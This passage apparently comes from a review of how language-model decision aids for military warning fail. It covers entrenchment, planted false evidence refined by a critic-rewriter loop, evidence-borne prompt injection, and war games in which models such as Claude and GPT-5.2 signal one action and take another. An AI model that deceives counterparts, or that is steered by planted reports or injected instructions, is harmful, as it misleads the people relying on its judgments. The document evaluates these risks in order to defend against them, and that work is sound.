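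The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on three kinds of question: forecasts of events after the models' training, opinions that Reddit users had invited others to challenge, and whether a conference had accepted a research paper. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 scores were positive. The average was 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. Each score measures a single step of reasoning, so the effect compounds over several steps. At 0.037 a step, two forecasts that start 20 percentage points apart would be about 29 points apart after ten steps, without any new evidence. Telling the models to think critically lowered the average score only from 0.075 to 0.072.

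On the forecasts, set-ups with higher scores were less accurate. Those that scored near 0 did slightly better than answering 50% every time, and those near 0.04 did worse. The paper decisions did not show the same link, and a correlation across set-ups can't prove that entrenchment caused the errors.

Rating mistakes probably make the score too low, because if the judge rates a starting belief too high by accident, the next rating will tend to be lower, which looks like the opposite of entrenchment.

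A more serious problem for warning is that a model that never changed its estimate would score 0, the same as a perfect reasoner. An agency that held to "war is unlikely" throughout a crisis would therefore pass. He et al. studied only how models' beliefs changed during their own reasoning, so their test needs to be paired with a second one that gives the model new evidence of known strength and checks that its estimate changes.

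### Contrary evidence with a known right answer

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, August 2026) tests language models on conclusions that hold until an exception turns up. For example, birds normally fly, so a given bird probably flies, but that conclusion no longer holds if the bird turns out to be a penguin. The researchers replaced the names of real things with invented words so that a model could not answer from memory, and a program worked out the correct answer after each new fact.

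The default reasoning task used facts about chains of general rules and their exceptions, while the inheritance task used facts about properties that pass down a hierarchy of categories. After each fact, the model had to say whether the conclusion still held. For cases where the model had just answered yes, the researchers subtracted its accuracy on facts that defeated the conclusion from its accuracy on facts that supported it. A large gap means the model handled facts that agreed with its previous answer much better than facts that contradicted it.

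| Model | Gap in default reasoning (percentage points) | Gap in inheritance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 67 | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55 | 36 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9 | 25 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 1 | 7 |

Across nine models, 17 of 19 pairings of model and task showed a statistically significant bias. One of the 17 was a gap of less than 1 point, for Qwen3-32B with reasoning on, so the sizes of the gaps are more informative than the count. In default reasoning, GPT-5.1, which the researchers classed as a standard model rather than a reasoning model, gave the right answer after only 3.5% of the facts that defeated its conclusion.

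In that task the models also labelled each new fact as strengthening the conclusion, weakening it or having no effect. GPT-5-mini labelled 95% of the defeating facts as weakening but gave up the conclusion after only 20% of them. Llama-3.1-70B labelled 85% as weakening and gave up the conclusion after 15%. Some of this mismatch may come from the wording, since in ordinary speech a weakened conclusion can still be likely. Tolcott's army analysts also recognised contrary reports but gave them too little weight.

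The labels also depended on the order of the questions. When the researchers asked for the label before the conclusion, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy in labeling the defeating facts fell from 97% to 26%. A column that marks some reports "contradicts the assessment" therefore does not prove that the model took them into account. In a safer design, the model rates each report separately and an ordinary program calculates the estimate from the ratings.

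The researchers did not include turns in which the model had answered no and new evidence supported the conclusion, so a general tendency to answer yes could produce part of the gap. The omitted case is the usual one in warning, where the standing answer to "Is an attack coming?" is no. Testers could check for this tendency by asking both "Is an attack coming?" and "Is the border going to stay quiet?"

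Telling a model to follow Bayes' rule does not seem to ensure that it will. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) had models decide in stages whether to convict a defendant. The models discounted weak late evidence that contradicted stronger earlier evidence, and they still departed from Bayesian reasoning when the prompt asked them to use it.

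Newer models have done better on a narrower test. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (October 2026) kept the evidence the same and changed only its position or the mix of items. The bias was 0.26 decibans for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.55 for Claude Opus 5. Decibans are a logarithmic measure in which ten decibans multiply the odds by ten, so these biases change the odds by about 6% and 14%. An estimate of 20% would move to 21% or 22%. This shift is small compared with the uncertainty in most intelligence, but the test did not measure how these models respond to a flat contradiction.

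### Looking for evidence that could prove a guess wrong

An aid that decides what to look up next can also be biased in its choice of questions. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. People who suspected "even numbers rising by two" could keep proposing triples such as 8, 10, 12 without learning that their guess was wrong, because those triples also fitted the real rule. Only 6 of the 29 got the rule right on their first announcement. Those six had proposed 1.79 triples that broke their current guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the rest.

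In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models 80 such puzzles in April 2026, allowing up to 45 tests per puzzle. The first triple always fitted several rules. For example, the numbers −9, 55 and −71 are all odd, mix positive and negative, include a multiple of three, and have the largest in the middle. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three sizes of Qwen3, and some were tested with reasoning both on and off.

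They also tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. In "Think in opposites", they told the model to pick one property of its last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. In "Dual goal", they told it to find two rules at once, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. The figures below are averages of the published success rates.

| Set-ups | No special prompt | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
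|---|---|---|---|
| Six with reasoning on | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five with reasoning off | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The prompts clearly helped only models that reasoned before answering. "Think in opposites" is the safer choice because it never lowered a model's success rate, while "dual goal" lowered it in three of the five set-ups without reasoning.

The researchers then trained Qwen3 models on answers produced with the opposites prompt, so that they would behave that way without the prompt. The behavior carried over to a different kind of puzzle and to mathematics. With five retries after a wrong answer, the smallest model solved 60% of the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, up from 33%. The largest model's score rose from 73% to 80%, which could be chance.

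Whoever asks an intelligence question must be willing to be wrong, and the answer must also be diagnostic, meaning more likely under one hypothesis than another. A prompt could tell the model to estimate the likelihood ratio of each possible answer before it searches. The answers in the puzzles were also always true, whereas an adversary can prepare false answers to the obvious questions.

### False evidence written to survive checking

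Wan, Wu and colleagues tested the opposite failure in *The Facade of Truth* (January 2026). They had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 false claims based on real news articles, at three levels of difficulty. The easy claims contained plain errors, while the hard ones stayed close to the article but twisted its meaning.

GPT-4.1 then produced supporting evidence in three roles. A planner drafted three short comments that implied the claim was true. A reviewer criticised how authentic each comment looked, and a refiner rewrote the comment to meet the criticism. The reviewer and refiner repeated their steps for up to five rounds. For the false claim that a solar eclipse would disrupt mobile phones in Latin America, the first draft was a remark from someone surprised to learn that eclipses affect phones. By the third round, it had become a segment on Chile's national broadcaster with interviews of local astronomers.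 Two human experts rated 89.5% of a sample of the finished evidence as credible.

The target models scored their belief in each claim from 1 (strong disbelief) to 5 (strong belief). The seven set-ups included GPT-5, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-72B. On average, refined evidence raised belief in the false claims by 93%. One item raised GPT-5's score by 85%, and three items at least doubled it. Using a better model made little difference. With three refined items supporting a hard claim, GPT-5 scored 3.91 and the much older GPT-3.5-turbo scored 4.07.

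As a remedy, Wan and colleagues added an "analyst" model that reads each item first, describes the deceptive intent behind it, and puts that description before the evidence as a warning. The table gives GPT-5's average belief in the hard claims.

| What GPT-5 read | Belief (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 1.94 |
| The claim with three first drafts | 1.72 |
| The claim with three items after one round | 3.57 |
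| The claim with three items after three rounds | 3.91 |
| The same items with warnings by GPT-4.1 | 2.81 |
| The same items with warnings by GPT-5 | 3.37 |
| The same items with warnings by Qwen2.5-72B | 3.51 |

The crude drafts made GPT-5 more doubtful, but a single round of criticism and rewriting reversed this effect. An adversary can run the same loop privately at almost no expense. The warnings helped, but belief stayed well above where it had started. They worked best when they came from GPT-4.1, the model that had also written the false evidence, and a defender can't count on using the same model as the adversary.

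The changed scores also affected advice. Wan and colleagues wrote 800 everyday questions, such as whether to get vaccinated, and compared GPT-5's answers with and without the planted evidence. The evidence changed GPT-5's recommendation on 29% of the questions. This rate may not apply to other claims, because Wan and colleagues chose claims on which the evidence had already misled GPT-5.

The models did not necessarily reason badly. They could not look anything up, and the prompt asked for their belief "based on the provided evidence". A person who read that a national broadcaster had interviewed astronomers about an eclipse would also take the claim more seriously. But the models did not allow for the chance that one author had invented all three items. A single cap on all the sources that one adversary could control, as suggested earlier for reassuring reports, would add that allowance.

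Evidence files can also carry hidden instructions to the model that reads them. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) recommends marking all case material as untrusted data and treating the model's output as a hypothesis to verify. These measures do not protect against a false report that contains no instruction.

### What suspicion costs when the evidence is true

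All 4,800 claims were false, so any method that made the models more sceptical would have looked like an improvement. A program that subtracted one point from every score would have done about as well as the best analyst. In signal detection terms, the results show that intent warnings move the threshold for belief, but they do not show that the warnings help a model separate true reports from planted ones.

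The check that Wan and colleagues ran on the method does not show whether an analyst model would also attribute deceptive intent to genuine evidence. GPT-5 identified about 99% of the fabricated items as supporting the claim, directly or indirectly, but genuine evidence can support a claim too. For example, a genuine photograph of bridging equipment on a river bank supports the conclusion that an army means to cross, and an analyst model asked for the deceptive intent behind the photograph could easily invent one.

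Suppose the chance of an attack is 5% and two genuine, independent reports arrive, each with a likelihood ratio of 10. Together they should raise the chance to 84%. If an intent warning leads the model to use only the square root of each ratio, about 3.2, the chance rises only to 34%. Leaders might mobilise at 84% but wait at 34%, in which case the adversary would benefit from the possibility of deception without planting any false evidence.

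Like suspicion in human analysts, the warnings improve accuracy only if they distinguish planted reports from genuine ones. If the analyst model warned about 95% of planted reports and 90% of genuine ones, a warning would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.06 and should have almost no effect on the model's judgment. If those rates were 60% and 10%, the ratio would be 6 and the method would be valuable. Until someone measures the rates on an agency's own kind of reporting, the aid should show the warning next to the report without changing the report's weight.

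### Proposing hypotheses

A decision aid can weigh only the explanations on its list. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a benchmark of how well language models draw up that list. The benchmark uses 988 finished documents, such as research papers, reports on computer outages and official accident investigations, with their conclusions removed. Fifteen models proposed hypotheses worth investigating, with reasons. A judge model compared two answers at a time, and each model was rated on its wins and losses, much as chess players are.

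Each model worked once on its own and once with a library of 12 structured analytic techniques from intelligence work, including analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), brainstorming and chronologies. The effect of adding the library ranged from a gain of 88 rating points for Kimi K2.5 to a loss of 58 for Claude Opus 4.6. The average effect across all 15 models was almost exactly zero.

The techniques' effect on the published ratings varied by field, which the overall average does not show. In the three scientific fields, where each answer was normally a single hypothesis, the techniques lowered the models' ratings by about 25 points on average. In finance, computer outages and accident investigation, where models could offer several hypotheses, the techniques helped 11 of the 15 and raised ratings by about 25 points on average. Warning is more like the second group. That gain is still modest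 compared with the gap of more than 300 points between the best and worst models, so choosing a better model would usually matter more than adding techniques.

In the logs, some models developed several good explanations in their intermediate work but left most of them out of the final answer, a fault the researchers call candidate compression. This is serious in a warning aid because it gives the missing explanations a prior of zero. A simple fix is to have a program outside the model save every hypothesis from every step and require a stated reason before removing one.

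The ratings measure how good hypotheses look, not necessarily whether they are right. The researchers entered the hypotheses from the original documents as an anonymous competitor, and three models ranked above this competitor overall. Even in accident investigation, the judge preferred Claude Sonnet 4.6's hypotheses to those from the official reports. Human experts ranked the models in nearly the same order as the judge, but like the judge, they did not know the outcomes. The benchmark was not designed to test cases with staged evidence, so it can't show whether a model would propose deception as a hypothesis unprompted.

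### How old the tested models are

Companies replace their models faster than researchers can publish tests of them.

| Test | Date | Some of the models tested | Newer models from the same companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 2025 | GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-6, DeepSeek V4, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Wan and colleagues | January 2026 | GPT-5, Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-6, Qwen 3.6 |
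| Jhaveri and colleagues | April 2026 | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B | GPT-6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.6 |
| Zhong and colleagues | July 2026 | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Sadhu and colleagues | August 2026 | GPT-5.1, Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-6 |

The error rates in these studies may not hold for current models. Newer models may well have overcome GPT-5.1's near-total failure to give up a conclusion, for instance. But weaknesses don't always fade as models improve, since GPT-5 was nearly as easy to mislead as GPT-3.5-turbo. The tests remain useful even where the results are out of date. An agency can rerun most of them and should do so whenever it changes models, because an upgrade could make an aid better at revising its conclusions but also easier to deceive.

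### Does reasoning before answering help?

Reasoning modes, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers, gave the largest improvement in any of these experiments. Turning reasoning on cut Qwen3-32B's gap in default reasoning from 67 points to 1, but GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, had a gap of 67. In the number puzzles, reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41%. The model made better use of each test result, although it did not choose better tests. For every 100 confirming tests, it ran 14 that could prove it wrong, down from 50.

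Reasoning made Qwen-turbo more susceptible to planted evidence. Its belief ratings for the hard false claims were about 2 out of 5 when the claims were presented alone, with reasoning on or off. After three refined items of planted evidence, the ratings rose to 3.36 with reasoning off and 4.05 with it on.

These results are consistent if reasoning mainly makes a model's answer follow more closely from the material it is given, which improves the answer when the material is true but worsens it when an adversary wrote the material. If so, a warning aid should use reasoning to combine reports, but a person or a separate program should set limits beforehand on how far the model trusts their sources.

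### Debate, fresh contexts and copies

Another popular remedy is to have models argue with each other. He and colleagues had each model debate a copy of itself and recalculated the Martingale Score. The table shows the six models' average scores with no special instructions.

| Questions | Reasoning alone | Debating a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.031 | −0.014 |
| Reddit opinions | 0.100 | 0.092 |
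| Paper decisions | 0.086 | 0.123 |

Debate may have removed the entrenchment in forecasting, where none of the debate scores differed significantly from zero. Entrenchment changed little for the Reddit opinions and was worse for the paper decisions. The debate scores are much noisier than the others, and one step of a debate may not be equivalent to one step of solitary reasoning, so only large differences are informative.

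Kim and Torr (2025), in *SINGLE LLM DEBATE, MOLACE*, explain why debate can fail. Debaters with similar designs or training data tend to make the same mistakes, and the majority then overrules whichever one is right. The wording of the question can also bias all of them at once. For example, someone who asks which health risks science has proved for the flavouring MSG will get a list of risks, although the scientific consensus is that it is safe. Similarly, an officer who asks a panel of models for the evidence that a build-up is an exercise biases them all towards that answer. Asking for evidence both for and against each hypothesis, then comparing the answers, would expose this bias with little effort.

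Their own remedy works inside a single model. They measure how the model's internal activity differs between a supporting and a challenging version of the same question, add that difference back at several strengths, and blend the answers. They report that this matched or beat debate with far less computing. The method requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models over the internet usually don't give.

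Fresh-context review means giving the evidence to a new session that has not seen the first session's conclusion. There is a good argument for it, since GPT-5.1 with default reasoning kept its initial answer in 43% of the conversations where the correct answer changed, and a new session has no initial answer to keep. But direct evidence is lacking. The retries in mathematics, for example, did not test it because they kept the whole earlier conversation. A simple experiment would give the same file to a session that had already reached a conclusion and to a new session, and record how often the two disagreed. The new session would get the reports in a different order.

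The reviewer must also receive the original reports. If it gets only the first session's summary, it misses everything the summary left out, including any hypothesis that candidate compression removed.

Agreement between sessions of the same model is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sessions can share errors. Suppose a model misjudges 20% of cases. If five sessions made their errors independently, a majority would be wrong in only 6% of cases. Suppose instead that in 15% of cases something misleads every session, such as a gap in the training data or a convincing planted report, and the remaining errors are independent. Each session is still wrong in 20% of cases, but the majority is now wrong in about 15%. Adding a hundred more sessions would not bring that figure below 15%. Agreement among five sessions should therefore count as little more than one opinion.

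Using models from different companies removes some shared causes of error, but models that read the same file can still be misled by it. In experiments by Wan and colleagues, evidence written by GPT-4.1 raised belief in the hard false claims in all seven set-ups, which used models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. To check a conclusion that may rest on planted reports, a second reviewer needs different sources from the first. If the first read intercepted messages, for example, the second could use satellite images of the railway yard.

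## War games and simulations

In the experiments with language models, researchers wrote the planted evidence in advance, so it stayed the same however the model responded. In a war game, the opponent can see which deceptions work and adjust them. Few published games have also measured how well a machine detects the deception.

### RAID: a machine against a four-person staff

From 2004 to 2008 DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a programme called RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making). Its software advised the commander of a simulated infantry company fighting irregular forces in a city. One module predicted the enemy's goals and movements, and another looked for decoys, feints and hidden units, partly by comparing what the enemy would give up to carry out a deception with what it would gain.

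*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes two experiments from 2005 that compared the RAID software with a staff of two intelligence experts and two operations experts. The same commander fought each battle twice, several days apart, once with RAID and once with the staff. Five experienced players ran the enemy force. They could use any tactics and did not know who or what was advising the commander.

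The commander scored higher with RAID than with the staff in 11 of the 18 pairs. If the two advisers were equally good, RAID would do at least that well about 24% of the time. The commanders had to follow RAID's general recommendations, so the score reflects its tactical advice as well as its reading of the enemy. RAID had a clearer advantage in predicting where enemy units would go, with the staff's average error twice as large as RAID's.

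The enemy players attempted nine feints. RAID identified four and the staff identified three. This difference is weak evidence that RAID detects feints better, because its result is consistent with a long-run detection rate from 14% to 79%. Ownby and Kott also do not report how often RAID or the staff mistook a real move for a feint, and a program that raised feint alerts freely might have found just as many.

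Both sides in these games could see the location, strength and movement of every unit, so the experiments tested how well players judged an opponent's intentions, but not how well they detected hidden forces. Israeli analysts faced a similar problem in 1973, when they could see the Egyptian army but misjudged what it was there to do. RAID and the experts each missed more than half of the feints.

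### When the enemy could hide

Later RAID experiments gave each side less information at the start, covering only 20–25% of the opposing force (Kott and Milks, 2016, *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*). The researchers scored each estimate by drawing circles around the places where RAID or the staff thought enemy units were, then enlarging the circles until they contained half of the real units. A radius of 76 metres was enough for 60% of RAID's estimates, while the staff's needed 115 metres to reach the same share. A radius of 50 metres was enough for 33.9% of RAID's estimates and 9.6% of the staff's.

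RAID kept its advantage when the enemy could hide, but the measure is generous. It leaves out the half of the enemy force that was hardest to find, which could include the ambush. It also does not penalise marking positions where there is no enemy. Someone who knew nothing about the enemy could score about 40 metres by spreading 400 marks evenly over the 2-by-2-kilometre battlefield. RAID probably gained little from this because it estimated the positions of individual units, but a warning aid scored this way could do well by raising alarms everywhere.

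DARPA had planned a better measure, described in *DARPA's Raiding the (Enemy’s) Mind* (2008), which counted both predicted actions that never happened and real actions that RAID failed to predict. Kott and Milks do not give results on that measure or say how many feints RAID found in the later games.

The staff made mistakes similar to those in the experiments on analysts. Kott, Buchler and Schaefer (2015) report in *Kinetic and Cyber* that staff members often fitted the enemy to a pattern they had learned and then discounted evidence against it, which led to gross errors when the enemy innovated. The staff's picture of the battle also tended to be less accurate in games where its members conferred more. Kott and colleagues suggest that conferring may have used up their attention, but people also confer more when a battle is confusing.

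### Language models on both sides of a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent and forecast the opponent's next action. It then publicly signaled what it intended to do and separately chose what it would actually do. Both players moved at once, and each saw the other's signal and action only on the following turn. The models therefore had to judge an opponent by whether it had kept its word on earlier turns, without seeing its current signal.

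The possible actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne gave each action a value from −95 to 1,000, which the models could not see, and counted an action as matching its signal if their values were within 50 points of each other.

| Model | Matched its signal | Went further than its signal | Fell short of its signal | Average error in forecasting the opponent | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
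|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 85 points | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 97 points | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 149 points | 8% |

GPT-5.2 underestimated aggression by an average of 43 points, while Gemini overestimated it by 55. Claude had almost no overall bias. Claude's advantage may come partly from easier games, since it played more of the open-ended ones, in which GPT-5.2 rarely did anything drastic.

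The 50-point margin misses the kind of deception that matters most for strategic warning. On Payne's scale, large military exercises score 40 and a full-scale conventional assault scores 80, so the difference between them falls within the margin. A state that announced an exercise and then invaded, as Egypt did in 1973, would therefore be counted as keeping its word, and a model that forecast the exercise would be credited with predicting the invasion.

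The same 50-point margin complicates Payne's most striking claim about deception, that Claude built trust at low stakes and broke it at high stakes. Claude's signals matched 84% of its actions below 200 points but only 27% of those between 200 and 500. Low on the scale, several actions fit within 50 points of each other, while neighbouring actions in the nuclear range are mostly 100 points or more apart. A small departure from a signal would therefore usually count as honest at the bottom of the scale and as a breach near the top. Claude may still have saved its deceptions for when the stakes were high, as Axelrod recommends, but these figures probably exaggerate the pattern.

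### What the models inferred from broken signals

When Claude went further than it had signalled, GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration". Payne calls this projection, because GPT-5.2 valued restraint and did not consider that Claude might be exceeding its signals deliberately. GPT-5.2's explanation had some basis, since the game included random accidents that pushed nuclear-level actions higher without the opponent's knowledge. Whether Claude was lying or misjudging itself, its record was a reason to expect it to go further than it signalled, but GPT-5.2's forecasts stayed too low.

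Claude made a different mistake about GPT-5.2, which often did less than it threatened. In open-ended games, Claude concluded that GPT-5.2 was bluffing and won all three of their matches. In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive and won all three. In one of these, Claude noted that its opponent had shown "100% reliability over 5 turns" and forecast another conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead used a nuclear weapon, which decided the game. Claude missed this move even though its forecasts were, on average, the best of the three models. Five consistent turns are weak evidence. Laplace's rule of succession would put the chance of a change on the next turn at 1 in 7, and GPT-5.2 had a reason to change because it was losing and this was the last turn.

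Gemini lost a game to GPT-5.2 in a similar way. On turn 18, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat but made only a conventional attack. Gemini interpreted this as another empty threat and predicted an all-out conventional effort next. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into full nuclear war.

Payne describes this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for not following through. But on turn 19 GPT-5.2 truthfully announced the campaign it chose, and Gemini could not see the announcement in time. Gemini wrongly assumed that a pattern would continue. Egypt's repeated mobilisations in 1973 encouraged the same mistake.

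A warning aid should keep separate records of an adversary's behavior in low-stakes and high-stakes situations. It should also widen the range of its estimates when the adversary's incentives change, for example as a deadline approaches.

### Few games, and no peaceful opponents

Payne's results come from very few games. If two players are equally good, one or the other will win all three matches a quarter of the time. The difference between GPT-5.2's results in open-ended and deadline games is better supported. Excluding games against itself, it won none of its four open-ended games and six of its eight deadline games. If deadlines made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time. But the deadline games also used different scenarios, including some in which the players' countries were fighting for survival, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

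Payne ran each game only once, but models often give different answers to the same question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to recommend actions in written nuclear scenarios, and gave each model every prompt five times. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the prompts about escalation. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. One different answer early in a game can change every later turn, so a single run of each of Payne's 21 games can't show how that game would usually go.

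Jensen and colleagues also added sentences that said the state's survival was in danger and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike. This raised the rate of nuclear recommendations clearly for only three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Changing the country the model was advising had a larger effect. The average rate was 31% for North Korea and about 10% for the United States in otherwise identical scenarios. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real nuclear doctrines. The scenarios have no opponent and no right answers, so they can't show whether a model assesses an adversary accurately. But they suggest that a warning aid's estimate could depend heavily on the adversary's name.

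The rules of a simulation also shape what its players do. In Payne's game, the side that took the more aggressive action on a turn gained territory, and enough territory won the game. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions. This may reveal something about the models, but never conceding is also sensible in a game that rewards escalation. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between AI-led nuclear states, and in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* they consider the source of such escalation an open question.

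For strategic warning, the most serious gap in RAID and Payne's game is that neither included a peaceful opponent. RAID's enemy had always decided to fight, and Payne's states were always in a crisis. An adviser that always expected aggression would have looked perceptive in both. Neither study can show how often a machine would warn of an attack when a country was only holding an exercise.

### A test of warning skill

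A better test would make the opponent's intention uncertain. Each game could cover six months in 26 turns, each representing a week. A red team, playing the adversary, would secretly draw one of three roles. An attacker would prepare a surprise attack and earn money only if no warning came in time. A peaceful state would hold exercises and earn money for avoiding an alarm. A bluffer would have no plan to attack but would earn money for making others fear an attack. Without bluffers, a threatening move would be too reliable a sign of attack. All three would have limited budgets, and moving troops would use up far more of the budget than issuing a false statement.

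After every turn, the red team would record in a sealed log whether it currently meant to attack. It could postpone or cancel an attack, and a warning about an attack it had planned and then cancelled would not count as a false alarm. The log would show whether the plan had been real, whereas historians can't settle whether Egypt planned to attack in May 1973 and then called it off.

Analysts alone, the aid alone, and analysts with the aid would all work from the same reports. Kott and Milks recommend this kind of comparison because an aid's raw error depends on how clever the deceiver is, and human experts with the same information face the same deceiver. But an aid can match the experts by sharing their mistakes. In 1973, a program as good as Aman's analysts would have passed, even though those analysts failed to warn of the war in time. The test should therefore also report the actual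 rates of misses and false alarms.

Suppose there are 60 games with a planned attack and 120 without one, and a group loses 2 points for each miss and 1 for each false alarm. A group that always raises the alarm loses 120 points, as does one that never raises it. The results below are invented.

| Group | Attacks caught in time | False alarms | d′ | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 48 of 60 | 48 of 120 | 1.1 | 72 |
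| Analysts with the aid | 45 of 60 | 24 of 120 | 1.5 | 54 |

The aid helps here. Analysts who use it miss three more attacks but raise half as many false alarms, and their higher d′ shows that they are better at telling when an attack is coming, not just less willing to warn.

 

If a miss were ten times as bad as a false alarm, the group with the aid would do slightly worse at these thresholds, losing 174 points against 168 for the analysts alone. It would have to raise the alarm more readily to benefit from its higher d′.

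Three variations would test the problems that matter most in warning:

- Some groups would start with a briefing that gives a well-supported reason why the adversary will not attack. Partway through, that reason would cease to hold, as Aman's did when Sadat decided on a limited war. The delay before each group changed its estimate would measure how strongly the assumption resisted evidence.
- Some red teams would get a copy of the aid to practise against. The fall in its score would show how much its performance depends on secrecy.
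- Some groups would read the same reports with a different country's name on them, to show how much of the estimate comes from the name.

RAID's researchers played two or three games a day, so 180 games would take two to three months. Even then, the margin of error on a 75% detection rate would be about 11 percentage points either way. Language models could play many more games as the red team, but they may tend to reason in the same ways as the aid, especially if both use the same model. In the tests by Wan and colleagues, warnings about false evidence worked best when they came from the model that had written the evidence. Designers could use AI red teams to search for the aid's weaknesses and human red teams to measure its performance.

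*Position* (Matlin, 2026) argues that war games with language models can expose failures but can't serve as safety cases, meaning evidence-based arguments that a system is safe to use. That limit applies here, since an aid that passes has withstood only the deceptions its opponents thought of. The players also know that one game in three includes an attack, so they will watch more closely than analysts who have seen ten years without one.

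## Systems in use and what practitioners report

Militaries and companies already use software that warns of attacks. Most published figures on its accuracy come from the people who built or sold it, and very few show how it performs when an adversary feeds it false evidence.

### Documented results and company claims

US forces in Afghanistan used a program called Raven Sentry until they withdrew in 2021. It looked for signs of coming Taliban attacks in unclassified data such as records of earlier attacks, weather, news and social media. Thomas Spahr, an army colonel who worked on it, reported that attacks followed about 70% of its most confident warnings, roughly the rate human analysts achieved. He predicts that adversaries will learn to trick such systems and corrupt their data.

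Raven Sentry could have a 70% success rate and still be no better a detector than the hypothetical aid used earlier to explain base rates, whose alarms were right 1 time in 12. The difference could arise because Taliban attacks were common. If 1 district in 10 suffered an attack in a given week, the hypothetical aid's alarms would be right 67% of the time, because odds of 1 to 9 multiplied by its likelihood ratio of 18 give 2 to 1. The 70% figure also leaves out attacks that came without a warning. But it may understate Raven Sentry's skill, since a warning could lead defenders to reinforce a district and the Taliban to call off the attack.

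Balakrishnan and colleagues cite Raven Sentry and the company Rhombus Power as signs of what AI could add to forecasting. They call Rhombus's forecast of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine "reportedly accurate", and Rhombus says it predicted the invasion with 80% certainty. One correct forecast is weak evidence of skill. A program that gave an 80% chance of invasion whenever Russia massed troops would have been right in 2022 and wrong in the spring of 2021, when Russia pulled many of them back. Outsiders would need dated forecasts from Rhombus's program for both build-ups, and for other crises that ended peacefully, to judge its skill.

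Public conflict-forecasting systems are easier to check. ViEWS, run by researchers in Sweden and Norway, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead, so anyone can compare them with what happened. Its organisers have also held competitions between models. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that some models may predict changes in one direction better than in the other, which a single accuracy score would hide. These systems estimate levels of violence, often in places already violent, and are not designed to predict whether a particular army on a quiet border is about to attack.

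Sellers of military software promise more. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) collects descriptions of such products from companies and agencies. The US contractor Leidos, for instance, advertises "accurate, global forecasts" of instability up to five years ahead. The paper cites research showing that few battle models, other than those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated.

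### What had changed by late 2026

In April 2025, Balakrishnan and colleagues found that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. Models have become far more capable since then, so that finding may be out of date, but public tests have not kept up well enough to show whether it is.

*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, July 2026) reviewed 74 studies. Many were about AI agents that choose their own search tools, follow up what they find and draft a report. Researchers had tested these agents only in benign conditions, although other papers in the review described attacks on the kinds of data the agents use. More than twenty studies named invented facts as a reliability problem, but only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system produced them. The rate was 4%, under favourable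 conditions that others could not reproduce.

Measured performance also depends on the test. In one study in the review, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, correctly answered 91% of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, while 30 human experts averaged 72%. Another study tested models on work closer to an analyst's by having them sort incoming reports, research them further and write an assessment. No model characterised complex attackers or wrote reports well enough for analysts. Newer models may do better, but an agency should still test them on the whole job, with some planted reports among the genuine ones.

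### Decoys and staged signals in Ukraine

*The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) draws on visits to Ukraine and interviews there. It describes an attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024. Before the attack, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines, which played recorded Ukrainian voices to suggest soldiers where there were none. Russia sends dozens of decoy drones almost every night to overload Ukraine's air defences and hide the real targets.

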